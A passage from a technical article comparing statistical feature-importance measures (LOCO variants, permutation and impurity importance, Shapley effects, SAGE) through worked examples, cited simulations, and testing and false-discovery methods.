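In a linear model this leaves $\beta_j^2$, so normalised LOCO meets linear agreement. The running example gives $2.56/0.64 = 4$ and $0.64/0.64 = 1$.

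It doesn't meet additive recovery, though. Take an additive model in which the part for $X_1$ is $x_1^2$, and let both features be standard normal with correlation $\rho$. Given $X_2 = x_2$, $X_1$ is normal with mean $\rho x_2$ and variance $1 - \rho^2$, and the variance of its square is

$$2(1-\rho^2)^2 + 4\rho^2x_2^2(1-\rho^2).$$

The average of $x_2^2$ is 1, so LOCO is $(1-\rho^2)(2 + 2\rho^2)$. Dividing by $1 - \rho^2$ gives a normalised score of $2 + 2\rho^2$, which is 2 for independent features and 2.72 at a correlation of 0.6. This dependence on correlation can change a ranking. In the model $x_1^2 + 1.5x_2$, $X_2$ scores 2.25 at any correlation, so it ranks above $X_1$ when the features are independent and below it at a correlation of 0.6.

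The score rises towards 4 because little variation in $x_1$ is left when the correlation is strong. Over a short range, a smooth function is nearly a straight line, so its variance divided by the variance of the feature is close to its squared slope. The average squared slope of $x_1^2$ is 4. With independent features, the same formula compares the variances over the whole distribution and gives 2. As the correlation grows, normalised LOCO therefore changes from measuring a ratio of overall variances to measuring an average squared slope.

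Decorrelated LOCO avoids this. It is the value that LOCO would take if $X_j$ kept its own distribution but were independent of the other features, divided by the variance of $X_j$. Under independence, the best prediction without $X_j$ is the average of $\mu$ over the feature's own distribution, so the numerator is the measure from Verdinelli and Wasserman's 2021 paper that appeared earlier. In an additive model the score is

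$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(f_j(X_j))}{\operatorname{Var}(X_j)},$$

which meets additive recovery. For $x_1^2$ it is 2 at any correlation.

Another variant, which averages the squared slope of $\mu$ with $X_j$ drawn independently of the other features, also meets additive recovery. Verdinelli and Wasserman list a third measure, based on the change in $\mu$ between two independent values of $X_j$. It is the same as decorrelated LOCO, because half the average squared difference between two independent draws is their variance.

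| Scores | Running example, $X_1$ and $X_2$ | Proxy variant, $X_1$ and $X_2$ | Part $x_1^2$, correlation 0 | Part $x_1^2$, correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOCO | 2.56, 0.64 | 0.64, 0 | 2 | 1.74 |
| Conditional permutation | 5.12, 1.28 | 1.28, 0 | 4 | 3.48 |
| Normalised LOCO | 4, 1 | 1, 0 | 2 | 2.72 |
| Decorrelated LOCO | 4, 1 | 1, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Average squared slope | 4, 1 | 1, 0 | 4 | 4 |

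The names can be confusing, because Reyero Lobo and colleagues call the normalised version "decorrelated".

### The price of decorrelation

Decorrelated LOCO, like any correlation-free score, depends on how the model extrapolates, because its estimate combines each case's value of $X_j$ with the remaining features of every other case. LOCO requires predictions only for combinations that occur.

Decorrelated LOCO is also more sensitive than LOCO to ordinary errors in the model. Suppose the fitted model for the running example is $2.2x_1 + x_2$, so the first coefficient is 10% too high. Decorrelated LOCO then gives $X_1$ a score of 4.84 instead of 4, an error of 21%. LOCO gives 2.52 instead of 2.56 if the refitted model is correct, because the mistake adds only $0.2^2 = 0.04$ to the full model's squared error. The true regression function minimises squared error, and small mistakes near a minimum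 have very little effect. Statisticians call the error in decorrelated LOCO first-order bias and the error in LOCO second-order bias.

LOCO has this advantage only if the analyst subtracts one model's error from the other's. The average squared difference between the two models' predictions is the same quantity in theory, but here it gives 3.11. Reyero Lobo and colleagues note that the second form needs a correction, although Verdinelli and Wasserman write their later estimator in that form.

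In principle, a correction can remove the first-order bias of decorrelated LOCO as well. It uses the density the features would have if they were independent, divided by their actual density. This ratio is very large where data are scarce, and it is hardest to estimate when the features are strongly correlated, which is when the measure would be most useful. Verdinelli and Wasserman eventually judged the correction impractical.

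Their 2021 paper instead offers ways to simplify the problem. One option is to assume that $\mu$ is a linear term in the feature of interest, $X_j$, plus an arbitrary function of the other features. The coefficient then comes from regressing the part of $Y$ that the other features don't explain on the part of $X_j$ that they don't explain. This gives 2 for $X_1$ in the running example, but it relies on the assumed form. Another option first discards every feature whose correlation with $X_j$ exceeds 0.5. In the running example, this would discard $X_2$ and give $X_1$ a score of 6.76, which is distorted in a different way because $X_1$ then gets credit for everything it reveals about $X_2$.

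No method can recover the coefficients when two features are perfectly correlated. If $X_1 = X_2$, the functions $2x_1 + x_2$, $3x_1$ and $3x_2$ make the same predictions on all possible data, but their decorrelated scores for $X_1$ are 4, 9 and 0. Ordinary LOCO is still defined and equals 0, while normalised LOCO is undefined because it becomes zero divided by zero.

### Four simulations

Verdinelli and Wasserman compared the measures in four simulated examples, each with 1,000 observations, and averaged the results over 100 repetitions. The feature of interest is $W$, and $Z_1, Z_2, \dots$ are the others. All features are standard normal except where stated, and the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance 1.

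1. $Y = 5W + \varepsilon$, with ten features, where $W$ and $Z_1$ have correlation $\rho$.
2. $Y = 5\cos(W) + 5\cos(Z_1) + \varepsilon$, with the same features.
3. $Y = 1.5WZ_1 + \varepsilon$ when $Z_2$ is positive and $Y = Z_3Z_4 + \varepsilon$ when it is negative, with correlation $\rho$ between $W$ and $Z_1$ and between $Z_3$ and $Z_4$.
4. $Y = 5W + \varepsilon$, where $Z_1$ is $3W^2$ plus noise with variance 1.

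In a preliminary test on a linear model with a coefficient of 5, ordinary random forests increasingly underestimated normalised LOCO as the correlation rose. The authors therefore fitted a linear regression first and used a forest only for the residuals.

One can calculate the true scores of $W$ for these designs, which helps separate the behaviour of the measures from estimation error.

| True score of $W$ | Example 1, $\rho = 0$ → 0.9 | Example 2, $\rho = 0$ → 0.9 | Example 3, $\rho = 0$ → 0.9 | Example 4 |
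|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOCO | 25 → 4.8 | 5.0 → 1.8 | 1.1 → 0.2 | 25 |
| Normalised LOCO | 25 → 25 | 5.0 → 9.5 | 1.1 → 1.1 | 25 |
| Decorrelated LOCO | 25 → 25 | 5.0 → 5.0 | 1.1 → 1.1 | 25 |
| Shapley value of explained variance | 25 → 14.9 | 5.0 → 9.0 | 0.5 → 0.7 | 25 |

In the simulations, correlation affected decorrelated LOCO least. In the second and third examples, the Shapley value sometimes moved in the opposite direction to LOCO. In the fourth example, the estimate of decorrelated LOCO was far too small. All the true scores are 25, because $Z_1$ depends on the size of $W$ but not its sign, and so doesn't help to predict $5W$. But the estimate uses predictions for combinations such as $W = 2$ and $Z_1 = 0$, although $Z_1$ is about 12 in the data when $W = 2$.

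Verdinelli and Wasserman conclude that normalised LOCO usually does better than the Shapley value, and they recommend it. The second example is a reason for caution, because even though the model is additive, the true normalised score at a correlation of 0.9 is almost double its value for independent features, and slightly further off than the Shapley value. The recommendation is most convincing when the regression function is close to linear.

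They also checked how often 90% intervals for the scores contained their targets. The method divides the data into five parts, computes a score from each, and slightly widens the range between the lowest and highest scores. Each score is about equally likely to fall above or below its median, so all five fall on the same side only about 6% of the time. Coverage was close to 90% or higher in most cases. But the target was the average of the estimator, which in the fourth example is far from the true score, so an interval that contains its target can still be far from the true score.

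### Testing whether a score is zero

All of these scores are zero for the same features, because rescaling a positive number never makes it zero. A test for a zero LOCO score can therefore also be used for the normalised and decorrelated versions, but the standard test fails.

Verdinelli and Wasserman explain the problem with a simpler quantity, the square of a mean. Suppose 100 observations have variance 1 and an unknown mean $m$, and we estimate $m^2$ by squaring the sample average. If $m = 1$, the estimate is roughly normal around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. If $m = 0$, the estimate averages 0.01, is never negative and is strongly skewed. LOCO is an average of squares, so the usual normal approximation also fails at zero, where it is needed for the test. For an irrelevant feature, the models with and without it have almost the same error on every case, so both the difference in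 error and its estimated variability shrink towards zero.

One solution is to measure the two models' errors on separate halves of the test data. The sampling noise this adds makes the difference in errors approximately normal, but it also hides weak effects. *Zipper* (2023) lets the two sets overlap by an adjustable amount. More overlap improves efficiency but raises the risk that the normal approximation fails.

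Verdinelli and Wasserman instead widen the usual interval by $s/\sqrt n$ on each side, where $s$ is the standard deviation of $Y$. This makes the interval valid in large samples but makes weak effects hard to detect. Their choice of $s$ is odd, because LOCO is in squared units of $Y$. If $Y$ is a price, recording it in cents instead of euros multiplies LOCO by 10,000 but the widening only by 100, so the currency unit could decide whether a feature passes the test.

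*Conditional Feature Importance revisited* offers a test that doesn't need the normal approximation. For each test case, it compares the model's error using the feature's original value with its error using a conditionally permuted value. If the feature is irrelevant and the replacement comes from the true conditional distribution, each error is equally likely to be the larger one. A Wilcoxon test, which uses only the signs and ranks of the differences, then has the correct false alarm rate in samples of any size. If the distribution is estimated, the false alarm rate can exceed its nominal level by at most the distance between the estimated and true distributions. On breast cancer data with an added irrelevant feature, this test found relevant features while controlling false alarms, whereas tests with a widened interval found nothing.

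The test still needs data that the model hasn't seen, because a model usually fits its own training cases better than altered ones. In *Semi-knockoffs*, Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial (2026) avoid setting data aside by comparing the model's errors under two replacements for the feature. The first replacement uses only the other features, and the second also uses the outcome. If the feature is irrelevant, the outcome adds no information about it, so the two replacements have the same distribution. Otherwise the second tends to be closer to the original value and to produce a smaller error. Neither replacement contains the original values, so it no longer matters that the model was trained on them.

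In simulations with 300 observations and 50 features, Semi-knockoffs did well where an important feature had a noisy copy. Averaging over five random replacements made Semi-knockoffs the most powerful of the methods tested. Its exact guarantee assumes that the analyst knows two averages of the feature, one given the other features and one given both the other features and the outcome. When these averages are estimated, the authors prove that the two error distributions converge as the sample grows, under conditions on the model, but they only conjecture that the signs of the differences behave as the test requires.

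### Controlling false discoveries

With hundreds of features, a valid test at the 5% level will flag many irrelevant ones. The false discovery rate is the expected share of irrelevant features among those selected. Semi-knockoffs controls it with a threshold from an older method called knockoffs. An irrelevant feature is as likely to have a negative score as a positive one, so we can use the number of scores below $-t$ to estimate how many irrelevant features score above $t$. If 20 features score above $t$ and one scores below $-t$, the estimated share is $(1 + 1)/20$, or 10%, where the extra 1 is a safety margin.

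Computing a p-value for each LOCO score and applying the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the standard way to control false discoveries, is a more obvious approach, but it can go badly wrong. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Model-Agnostic Importance Measures* (Wen, Ren and Zou, 2026) shows that if all features share the same split of the test data, irrelevant features get almost the same random error and pass or fail together. In a simulation with 250 features, a tenth of them relevant, the procedure had an average false discovery rate of 14.6%, below the target of 20%, and found an average of 16.2% of the relevant features. Selecting every feature in 16.2% of the runs and none in the others would give the same averages, and Wen and colleagues confirm that individual runs tended to be all or nothing.

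Their own method, MAS, splits the test data separately for each feature and replaces the feature with a constant $c$ instead of refitting. For a standardised feature in a linear model, the score is $(1 + c^2)\beta_j^2$, which doesn't shrink as the correlation rises. In the same simulation, MAS found 65.5% of the relevant features with a false discovery rate of 19.3%. LOCO scores with the same separate splits found only 1.2% and took more than a hundred times as long.

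A larger constant makes relevant features easier to detect but forces the model to predict further from its training data, and in some simulations the largest constant pushed false discoveries slightly above the target. The guarantee for MAS holds only in large samples and requires the fitted model to approach the best possible one. Knockoffs require a good model of how the features are distributed. With strongly correlated, heavy-tailed features, the false discovery rate for knockoffs rose to 29.5%, against a target of 20%, while the rate for MAS with a combination of several learning algorithms was 20.4%.

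## Permutation importance and impurity importance in trees

Conditional permutation refines a simpler and much more popular method. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman introduced random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, and proposed measuring a feature's importance by shuffling its column in the data.

### What shuffling measures

Permutation importance takes four steps:

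1. Train a model and record its average error on a set of cases.
2. Shuffle the values of feature $j$ among the cases, leaving all other columns alone.
3. Compute the average error of the same model on the altered cases.
4. Subtract the first error from the second.

Breiman measured each tree's error on the cases left out of its training data. For other models, analysts use either training or test data.

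A shuffled value behaves like a draw $X_j'$ from the feature's own distribution, independent of everything else. Suppose the model is the true regression function and the error is squared error. The noise then adds the same amount to both errors and cancels:

$$E\bigl[(Y - \mu(X_j', X_{-j}))^2\bigr] - E\bigl[(Y - \mu(X))^2\bigr] = E\bigl[(\mu(X_j', X_{-j}) - \mu(X))^2\bigr].$$

In an additive model, every term except $f_j$ appears in both predictions and cancels too. This leaves the average squared difference between two independent draws of $f_j$:

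$$E\bigl[(f_j(X_j') - f_j(X_j))^2\bigr] = 2\operatorname{Var}(f_j(X_j)).$$

Permutation importance is 8 and 2 for the two features in the running example, and 2 and 0 in the proxy variant, at any correlation. It therefore satisfies additive recovery, and on the variance scale it satisfies linear agreement up to a factor of 2. Conditional permutation importance is 5.12 and 1.28 in the running example and satisfies neither axiom.

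For linear models, an exact version holds in finite samples. Hooker and Mentch (2019) show in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that when least squares estimates the coefficient $\hat\beta_j$, the permutation score on the training data, averaged over all shuffles, is twice $\hat\beta_j^2$ times the feature's spread in the sample. Correlation between features affects this score only by making $\hat\beta_j$ less certain.

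When features interact, their correlation affects the permutation score. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, equate a perfect model's permutation score with twice the decorrelated measure of Verdinelli and Wasserman (before its division by the feature's variance). The equality holds for additive models but not in general, because only the shuffled prediction uses independent values. The original prediction still uses the correlated values, so when the model is a product of two features, the score changes with their correlation.

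### Predictions where there are no data

Like any marginal removal, shuffling makes a fitted model extrapolate. In Hooker and Mentch's example, a model uses both gender and pregnancy, and shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men. Suppose two standard normal features have a correlation of 0.6. After shuffling, about 4% of cases have an $X_2$ more than three conditional standard deviations from its expected value given $X_1$, compared with 0.3% of real cases. At a correlation of 0.9, about a third of shuffled cases are that far away.

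Hooker and Mentch tested the consequences on a linear model with ten features, all uniform between 0 and 1. The first five had a coefficient of 1, the sixth had 0, and the others had 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. Only the first two, $X_1$ and $X_2$, were ever correlated. They trained random forests, small neural networks and linear regressions on 2,000 cases and ranked the features by permutation importance. When $X_1$ and $X_2$ were uncorrelated, all three kinds of model produced the right order. At a correlation of 0.9, the forests and networks ranked $X_1$ and $X_2$ above the three other features with the same coefficient, and often above the feature with a coefficient of 1.2.

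The linear regressions still got the order right because the true function was linear, and a linear model's coefficients determine its predictions everywhere. If the function had been curved, a linear regression could have gotten the order wrong.

In a second experiment, $X_1$ and $X_2$ had coefficients of 0.8, which should give them an average rank of 4, counting from the least important feature. Their inflated rank fell as the sample grew under both weak and strong correlation, but under strong correlation it never went below 5, even with 5,000 cases.

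A third experiment shows why the forests make this mistake. The outcome was $X_1$ plus a little noise, $X_2$ was irrelevant, and the two features had a correlation of 0.9. Suppose a case has both features near 0.1, and shuffling changes its $X_2$ to 0.9. A tree predicts the average outcome of the training cases in the same leaf. No training case resembles the shuffled one, so it lands in a leaf with cases from one end of the data or the other. Some trees therefore predict about 0.1 and others about 0.9, which changes the forest's average prediction and gives $X_2$ a positive score. Neural networks' predictions in regions without training data instead vary a lot from one simulated dataset to the next.

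Other researchers had reported since 2007 that random forests exaggerate the importance of correlated features. Hooker and Mentch mainly explained why this happens, and they recommended refitting the model or using conditional permutation instead.

Borgonovo and colleagues still regard unrestricted shuffling as flawed for this reason, and propose better ways to restrict it. One method shuffles only prediction errors, like the newer version of conditional permutation above, but first converts each feature to a normal scale and then converts the result back. For two uniform features with a correlation of 0.95, shuffling the errors without the conversion put some cases outside the possible range, and the conversion prevented this. If the converted features are jointly normal, the new cases provably have the same distribution as the real ones.

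But this is still conditional permutation, so the importances in the running example are no longer 8 and 2, even for a perfect model. Another of their proposals averages the squared slopes over short steps, like those in an ALE plot. For a linear model, this gives $\beta_j^2\operatorname{Var}(X_j)$ divided by the variance of $Y$, which keeps the ratio of 4 to 1.

### The meaning of a positive score

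Researchers also disagree about what a positive permutation score means. Ewald and colleagues connect it to marginal association, meaning that the feature on its own carries information about the outcome. They consider the score unsuitable for judging whether a feature is still needed once the others are known.

They prove only that a positive score implies marginal association if the feature is independent of the other features given the outcome. Without that condition, the implication can fail. Suppose $X_1$ and $Y$ are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, $X_2$ is an exact copy of $X_1$, and the model is $x_1 - x_2$. The model always predicts 0, which is the best possible prediction. Shuffling $X_1$ raises the expected squared error from 1 to 3, so an irrelevant feature scores 2.

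Reyero Lobo and colleagues reject the connection altogether. For the true regression function, they prove that the score is zero exactly when the function doesn't depend on the feature. With additive noise, that is the minimal axiom. A proxy feature scores zero although it is associated with the outcome. With the two coins from the earlier example it is the other way round, and each gets a positive score. (Ewald and colleagues use the coins themselves to show the limits of their own result.)

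As with LOCO, much of this depends on whether the score describes the fitted model, as Ewald and colleagues hold, or the regression function. Reyero Lobo and colleagues are clearly right about the regression function, as the values 2 and 0 in the proxy variant show. But their practical advice also requires that a well-trained model no longer use irrelevant features. Formally, replacing an irrelevant feature's values must change the fitted model's predictions by an average amount that tends to zero as the training set grows.

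They expect this because averaging out an irrelevant feature can only lower a model's expected error, so training should remove the feature. But training lowers the error on real cases, while the score depends on shuffled ones, where a model that is excellent on real cases can still be poor.

Least squares in the proxy variant shows how much this matters. With $n$ training cases and noise of variance 1, the average permutation score of the unused $X_2$ on new data is approximately

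$$\frac{2\rho^2}{(1-\rho^2)\,n}.$$

| Correlation | Score of the proxy, 100 cases | Score of the proxy, 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.0009 |
| 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.01 |

The assumption holds here because every row tends to zero. But with a correlation of 0.99 and 100 cases, the proxy's average score is 1, half the score of 2 that $X_1$ should get, even though the analyst has fitted the right kind of model.

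A simulation by Ewald and colleagues contains evidence for both positions. The outcome was $X_4 + X_5 + X_4X_5$ plus noise, $X_3$ was a close proxy for $X_4$, and $X_1$ and $X_2$ were irrelevant near-copies of each other. As Reyero Lobo and colleagues would predict, permutation importance in a random forest trained on 7,000 cases identified $X_4$ and $X_5$ but not $X_3$, although $X_3$ is strongly associated with the outcome. Ewald and colleagues list only $X_5$ as needed given all the other features, but $X_4$ is needed too, because $X_3$ reproduces it imperfectly. Dropping $X_4$ would add about 0.02 to the squared error, twice the variance of the noise.

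The linear model in the same simulation went wrong by including the terms $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$, which almost cancel on real cases. It still explained 99.7% of the variance in the test data. Shuffling $X_1$ breaks the cancellation and adds about $2 \times 0.36^2 = 0.26$ to the squared error, 25 times the model's original test error. Reyero Lobo and colleagues correctly call this an estimation problem caused by near-identical features, but an analyst can only score the fitted model, which is itself an estimate.

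Their own simulation used ten normally distributed features, with a correlation of 0.6 between neighbours and less between features further apart. The outcome was $X_0 + 2X_1 - X_4^2 + X_7X_8$, and they trained a gradient boosting model, which adds up many small trees, on 5,000 cases. The unused features had permutation scores of about zero but positive Shapley values of predictive power. This is a fairly mild test, because shuffling produces few extreme cases at a correlation of 0.6.

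They also tried correlations of up to 0.9, up to 100 features and more than a dozen learning algorithms. Irrelevant features again scored close to zero, except in some highly correlated settings, where they got small positive scores with neural networks and nearest-neighbour models. This is unsurprising for nearest neighbours, since the distance between two cases depends on every feature.

The evidence from real data is weaker. Ewald and colleagues warned, in the context of daily bike rental records, that permutation importance can give high scores to features unrelated to rentals. Reyero Lobo and colleagues reply that the feature "year" scored zero, but one zero score in one dataset can't refute a claim about what is possible. Ewald and colleagues' version of the data also includes the number of days since the start of 2011, which determines the year exactly. If the data used by Reyero Lobo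 and colleagues included it too, "year" may have scored zero only because the model used the day count instead.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues concede that "year" may matter, so they added an artificial irrelevant feature with a correlation of 0.9 to a combination of the real ones. It also scored zero. This is better evidence, although they report no significance test. They know of no fully valid test for permutation scores, and the ordinary t-test produces too many false positives when features are strongly correlated.

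### Impurity importance

Forests offer a second measure, which needs no shuffling and no extra predictions. To grow a regression tree, the algorithm repeatedly splits the cases in two, choosing the feature and threshold that most reduce the variance of the outcome within the two parts. Mean decrease in impurity, or impurity importance, credits each reduction to the feature used for the split:

$$\text{MDI}_j = \sum_{A \text{ split on } j} p_A\,\Delta_A,$$

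where $p_A$ is the share of cases that reach the split $A$ and $\Delta_A$ is the reduction in variance there. A forest's score is the average over its trees.

Scornet (2020) shows in *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression* that these reductions add up to the variance of the outcome minus the variance left in the leaves. The measure is therefore complete, since the scores divide up the variance that the tree explains. Completeness for explained variance conflicts with additive recovery when features are correlated, so impurity importance can generally recover the parts of an additive model only if the features are independent.

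Scornet proves that in an additive model with continuous components $f_j$, independent uniform features and normal noise, the impurity importance of feature $j$ converges to $\operatorname{Var}(f_j(X_j))$, which is half the permutation score. The trees must be deep enough to approximate the function, but splitting must stop while the leaves still contain many cases.

For example, in the model $2X_1 + X_2$ with independent features uniform between 0 and 1, the best first split is on $X_1$ at 0.5, which reduces the variance by 0.25. Each further round of halving on $X_1$ removes a quarter as much as the previous one, so the total is $0.25 + 0.0625 + \dots = 1/3$, the variance of $2X_1$. Similarly, the rounds on $X_2$ add up to $1/12$. The order of the splits doesn't affect these totals, because a split on $X_1$ leaves the distribution of $X_2$ unchanged.

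When two features are correlated, splitting on one also narrows the range of the other, and the first feature gets credit for both. Scornet analyses the model $X_1 + X_2 + \alpha X_3$, where $X_3$ is independent of the other two features and the pair $(X_1, X_2)$ is spread evenly over small squares along the diagonal. With two squares, the correlation between $X_1$ and $X_2$ is 0.75, and the tree splits on $X_3$ first only if $|\alpha|$ is at least 2, twice the coefficient of $X_1$ or $X_2$.

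The scores of $X_1$ and $X_2$ together converge to 0.29, the variance of $X_1 + X_2$, but nothing determines how this total is divided between them. One tree gives $X_1$ a score of 0.27 and $X_2$ a score of 0.02, and an equally good tree reverses these scores, even though the two features play identical roles.

Averaging over many different trees evens this out, and Scornet recommends it. But forests create different trees partly by considering only a random subset of features at each split, which raises the scores of proxies. In the proxy variant, a tree that considers both features at each split always splits on $X_1$, so $X_2$ scores zero. If the forest considers one random feature per split, half of its trees start with $X_2$. That split alone removes 0.23 of the 1 unit of explained variance, so the proxy's score is at least 0.11.

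When features interact, their impurity importance can depend on the order of splits, even if they are independent. For $4X_1X_2$ with uniform features, a tree can split first on $X_1$, removing 0.25 of the variance, and then on $X_2$ in both halves, removing 0.3125. Another tree can split on $X_2$ first and reach the same four cells with the credits swapped. The later split gets more credit in both trees, so counting which features appear near the top of a tree is also a poor guide to importance.

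In deep trees, the problem is instead that the scores include noise. If every leaf contains a single case, no variance is left in the leaves, so the scores add up to the whole variance of the outcome. In the running example with noise of variance 7.4, half of the total would be noise, and irrelevant features would receive part of it. Scornet advises never computing impurity importance from fully grown trees. Random forests normally consist of such trees, so following this advice means growing a second, shallower forest just for the scores.

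## Dividing explained variance among correlated features

Impurity importance divides explained variance among the features, but the shares depend on where the trees happen to split. Other measures use an explicit rule to divide it, though no such rule can satisfy additive recovery when features are correlated. In the running example, $2X_1$ and $X_2$ account for 4 and 1 of the 7.4 units, and the rules differ in how they divide the remaining 2.4, which comes from the correlation.

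### Shapley effects

Statisticians first worked on this problem for linear regression. In 1980, Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed adding the features to a regression one at a time, in every order, and averaging the increase in $R^2$ that each feature brings. This measure is now called LMG. In 2014, Art Owen applied the same idea to functions of any form. The resulting Shapley effects are the Shapley values of the game in which a subset $S$ of the features is worth the variance it explains, $\operatorname{Var}(E[\mu(X) \mid X_S])$. The two measures agree for a linear function of jointly normal features. Most authors divide Shapley effects by the total so that they add up to 1, but the numbers below are in units of variance.

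In the running example, averaging over the two orders gave 4.66 for $X_1$ and 2.74 for $X_2$. For any linear function of two standard normal features with correlation $\rho$, the Shapley effect of $X_1$ is

$$\phi_1 = \beta_1^2 + \rho\beta_1\beta_2 - \frac{\rho^2}{2}(\beta_1^2 - \beta_2^2),$$

and swapping the indices gives $\phi_2$. Each feature gets its squared coefficient and half of the covariance term. The last term then moves some credit from the feature with the larger coefficient to the other one, because a feature that comes first gets credit for what it reveals about the second. In the running example, each feature gets 1.2 of the 2.4, and then 0.54 moves from $X_1$ to $X_2$.

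In the proxy variant, this transfer is the only credit that $X_2$ receives. It amounts to $\rho^2/2 = 0.18$, which leaves $X_1$ with 0.82.

Shapley effects are complete, and they are never negative because adding a feature can't reduce the explained variance. Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022) note in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* that these are the two main properties statisticians have wanted from importance measures for linear regression. But Shapley effects can violate additive recovery by a large amount. If the second part of the running example changes from $X_2$ to $5X_2$, the Shapley effect of $X_1$ rises from 4.66 to 13.78, although its own part is still $2X_1$ and its LOCO score would stay at 2.56.

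The 0.18 also violates both functional dependence and the minimal axiom. Since no contribution is negative, a Shapley effect is zero only if the feature adds nothing to any subset. Reyero Lobo and colleagues describe this as requiring independence from the outcome and from all other features, which is slightly too strict, because two irrelevant features correlated only with each other both score zero. An irrelevant feature correlated with a useful one generally scores above zero. Herin and colleagues report that researchers call this "Shapley's joke".

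Shapley effects also take a lot of computation, even if the analyst samples feature subsets instead of evaluating all of them. Verdinelli and Wasserman cite a result by Williamson and Feng that the number of sampled subsets must grow in proportion to the number of cases, which can require refitting the model thousands of times.

### Four cases

Verdinelli and Wasserman illustrate the effect of correlation with the model

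$$Y = \beta X_1 + \gamma X_2 + \dots + \gamma X_d + \varepsilon,$$

where every feature has variance 1. They compare independent features with identical ones, and a model that uses only $X_1$ with a model that uses everything except $X_1$.

| Case | Coefficients | Features | LOCO of $X_1$ | Shapley effect of $X_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\beta \neq 0$, $\gamma = 0$ | independent | $\beta^2$ | $\beta^2$ |
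| 2 | $\beta \neq 0$, $\gamma = 0$ | identical | 0 | $\beta^2/d$ |
| 3 | $\beta = 0$, $\gamma \neq 0$ | independent | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | $\beta = 0$, $\gamma \neq 0$ | identical | 0 | $\gamma^2(d-1)^2/d$ |

For the last entry, the 2023 preprint of their paper gives $\gamma^2d^2$, which can't be right because it is more than the total explained variance. When all features equal $X_1$, the regression function is $(d-1)\gamma X_1$, with variance $(d-1)^2\gamma^2$. The scores must add up to this variance by efficiency and be equal by symmetry, so each is $\gamma^2(d-1)^2/d$. With ten features and $\gamma = 1$, each score is 8.1 out of a total of 81, while the preprint's formula gives 100. The correction doesn't affect their argument that an unused feature can get a large score.

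Verdinelli and Wasserman consider the Shapley effect misleading in both cases with identical features, because it is close to zero for large $d$ in case 2, where the model uses $X_1$, and can be large in case 4, where the model doesn't. But if $\beta = (d-1)\gamma$, the two cases produce the same data, and the two formulas in the table give the same number. Verdinelli and Wasserman are then objecting that the same score is both too small and too large, and no measure computed from the data could meet both objections.

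The criticism is more convincing when the correlation is high but not perfect, because the data then determine the coefficients. With two features and a correlation of 0.99, the Shapley effect of $X_1$ is $0.51\beta^2$ when the model uses only $X_1$ and $0.49\gamma^2$ when it uses only $X_2$, so a feature the model ignores scores almost as high as the one it uses.

### Should a proxy get credit?

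Defenders of Shapley effects see this sharing as an advantage. Iooss and Prieur, in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017), analyse a linear model with three normally distributed features, two of which are correlated. The independent feature is assigned the variance of its own term. The other two share the contribution of their correlation, and their effects are equal when the correlation is perfect. Williamson and Feng, whom Verdinelli and Wasserman quote, make a similar point about two collinear features that each predict the outcome. Earlier measures would give both features zero importance, even though either one would be useful.

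A proxy carries predictive information, which matters to someone like the lender who can't get income data. Covert and colleagues also say that crediting a feature the model doesn't use can be desirable.

This is a good reason to report how much a proxy predicts, but a weaker reason to report its Shapley effect. In the proxy variant, $X_2$ explains 0.36 units of variance alone and none beyond what $X_1$ explains. Both numbers are useful in practice. The Shapley effect is their average, 0.18, and it would fall if the dataset contained more copies of $X_2$, even though $X_2$ would predict the outcome just as well.

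### SAGE with conditional and marginal removal

Covert and colleagues introduced SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), which starts from a fitted model instead of the regression function. The value of a subset of features is how much it reduces the model's expected loss, compared with always predicting the average. SAGE scores are the Shapley values of this game. With squared error, conditional removal and a perfect model, they equal the Shapley effects.

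With an imperfect model they differ. Suppose the fitting procedure again returns $2.6x_1$ for the running example. Removing $X_1$ conditionally leaves the prediction $1.56x_2$, which still reduces the loss by 4.43. The SAGE scores are 4.54 for $X_1$ and 2.22 for $X_2$, so $X_2$ gets about a third of the credit even though it is absent from the model's formula.

Conditional distributions are hard to estimate, so the algorithm that Covert and colleagues propose for practical use draws missing features from their marginal distribution. They acknowledge that the scores then reflect the model's mechanism more and the information in the features less. For a linear model, the change has a simple form. Suppose the features have mean zero and the model is the true regression function. After marginal removal, the prediction from $S$ is $\sum_{i \in S}\beta_iX_i$, and the reduction in loss is

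$$v(S) = 2\sum_{i \in S}\beta_i\operatorname{Cov}(X_i, Y) - \operatorname{Var}\Bigl(\sum_{i \in S}\beta_iX_i\Bigr).$$

Feature $j$ contributes $2\beta_j\operatorname{Cov}(X_j, Y)$ to the first part whatever else is in $S$. The Shapley value divides the variance in the second part by giving each feature its own variance term and half of every covariance term it appears in, which comes to $\beta_j\operatorname{Cov}(X_j, Y)$. Subtracting this gives

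$$\phi_j = \beta_j\operatorname{Cov}(X_j, Y).$$

In the running example, the covariances with $Y$ are 2.6 and 2.2, so the scores are 5.2 and 2.2. Each feature gets its squared coefficient plus half of the 2.4. A proxy has a coefficient of zero, so it scores zero.

Marginal removal doesn't restore additive recovery here, although it does for single predictions. If the second part of the model becomes $5X_2$, the score of $X_1$ rises from 5.2 to 10. This happens because the squared error of an additive model doesn't split into separate parts the way its predictions do.

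The scores can also be negative, like the −0.2 for $X_2$ at a correlation of −0.6. High values of $X_2$ then tend to come with low values of the more important $X_1$, so $X_2$'s covariance with the outcome is negative. Dropping $X_2$ would still make the best possible predictions worse.

At a correlation of −0.5, the covariance and the score are zero. Using $X_2$ on its own with its coefficient of 1 raises the expected loss by 1, and adding it to $X_1$ lowers the loss by 1. The zero score contradicts Reyero Lobo and colleagues' proposition that SAGE with marginal removal satisfies the minimal axiom. Irrelevant features do always score zero, but the axiom also requires relevant features to have nonzero scores, and $X_2$ is relevant here, as its LOCO score of 0.75 shows.

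### Proportional marginal effects

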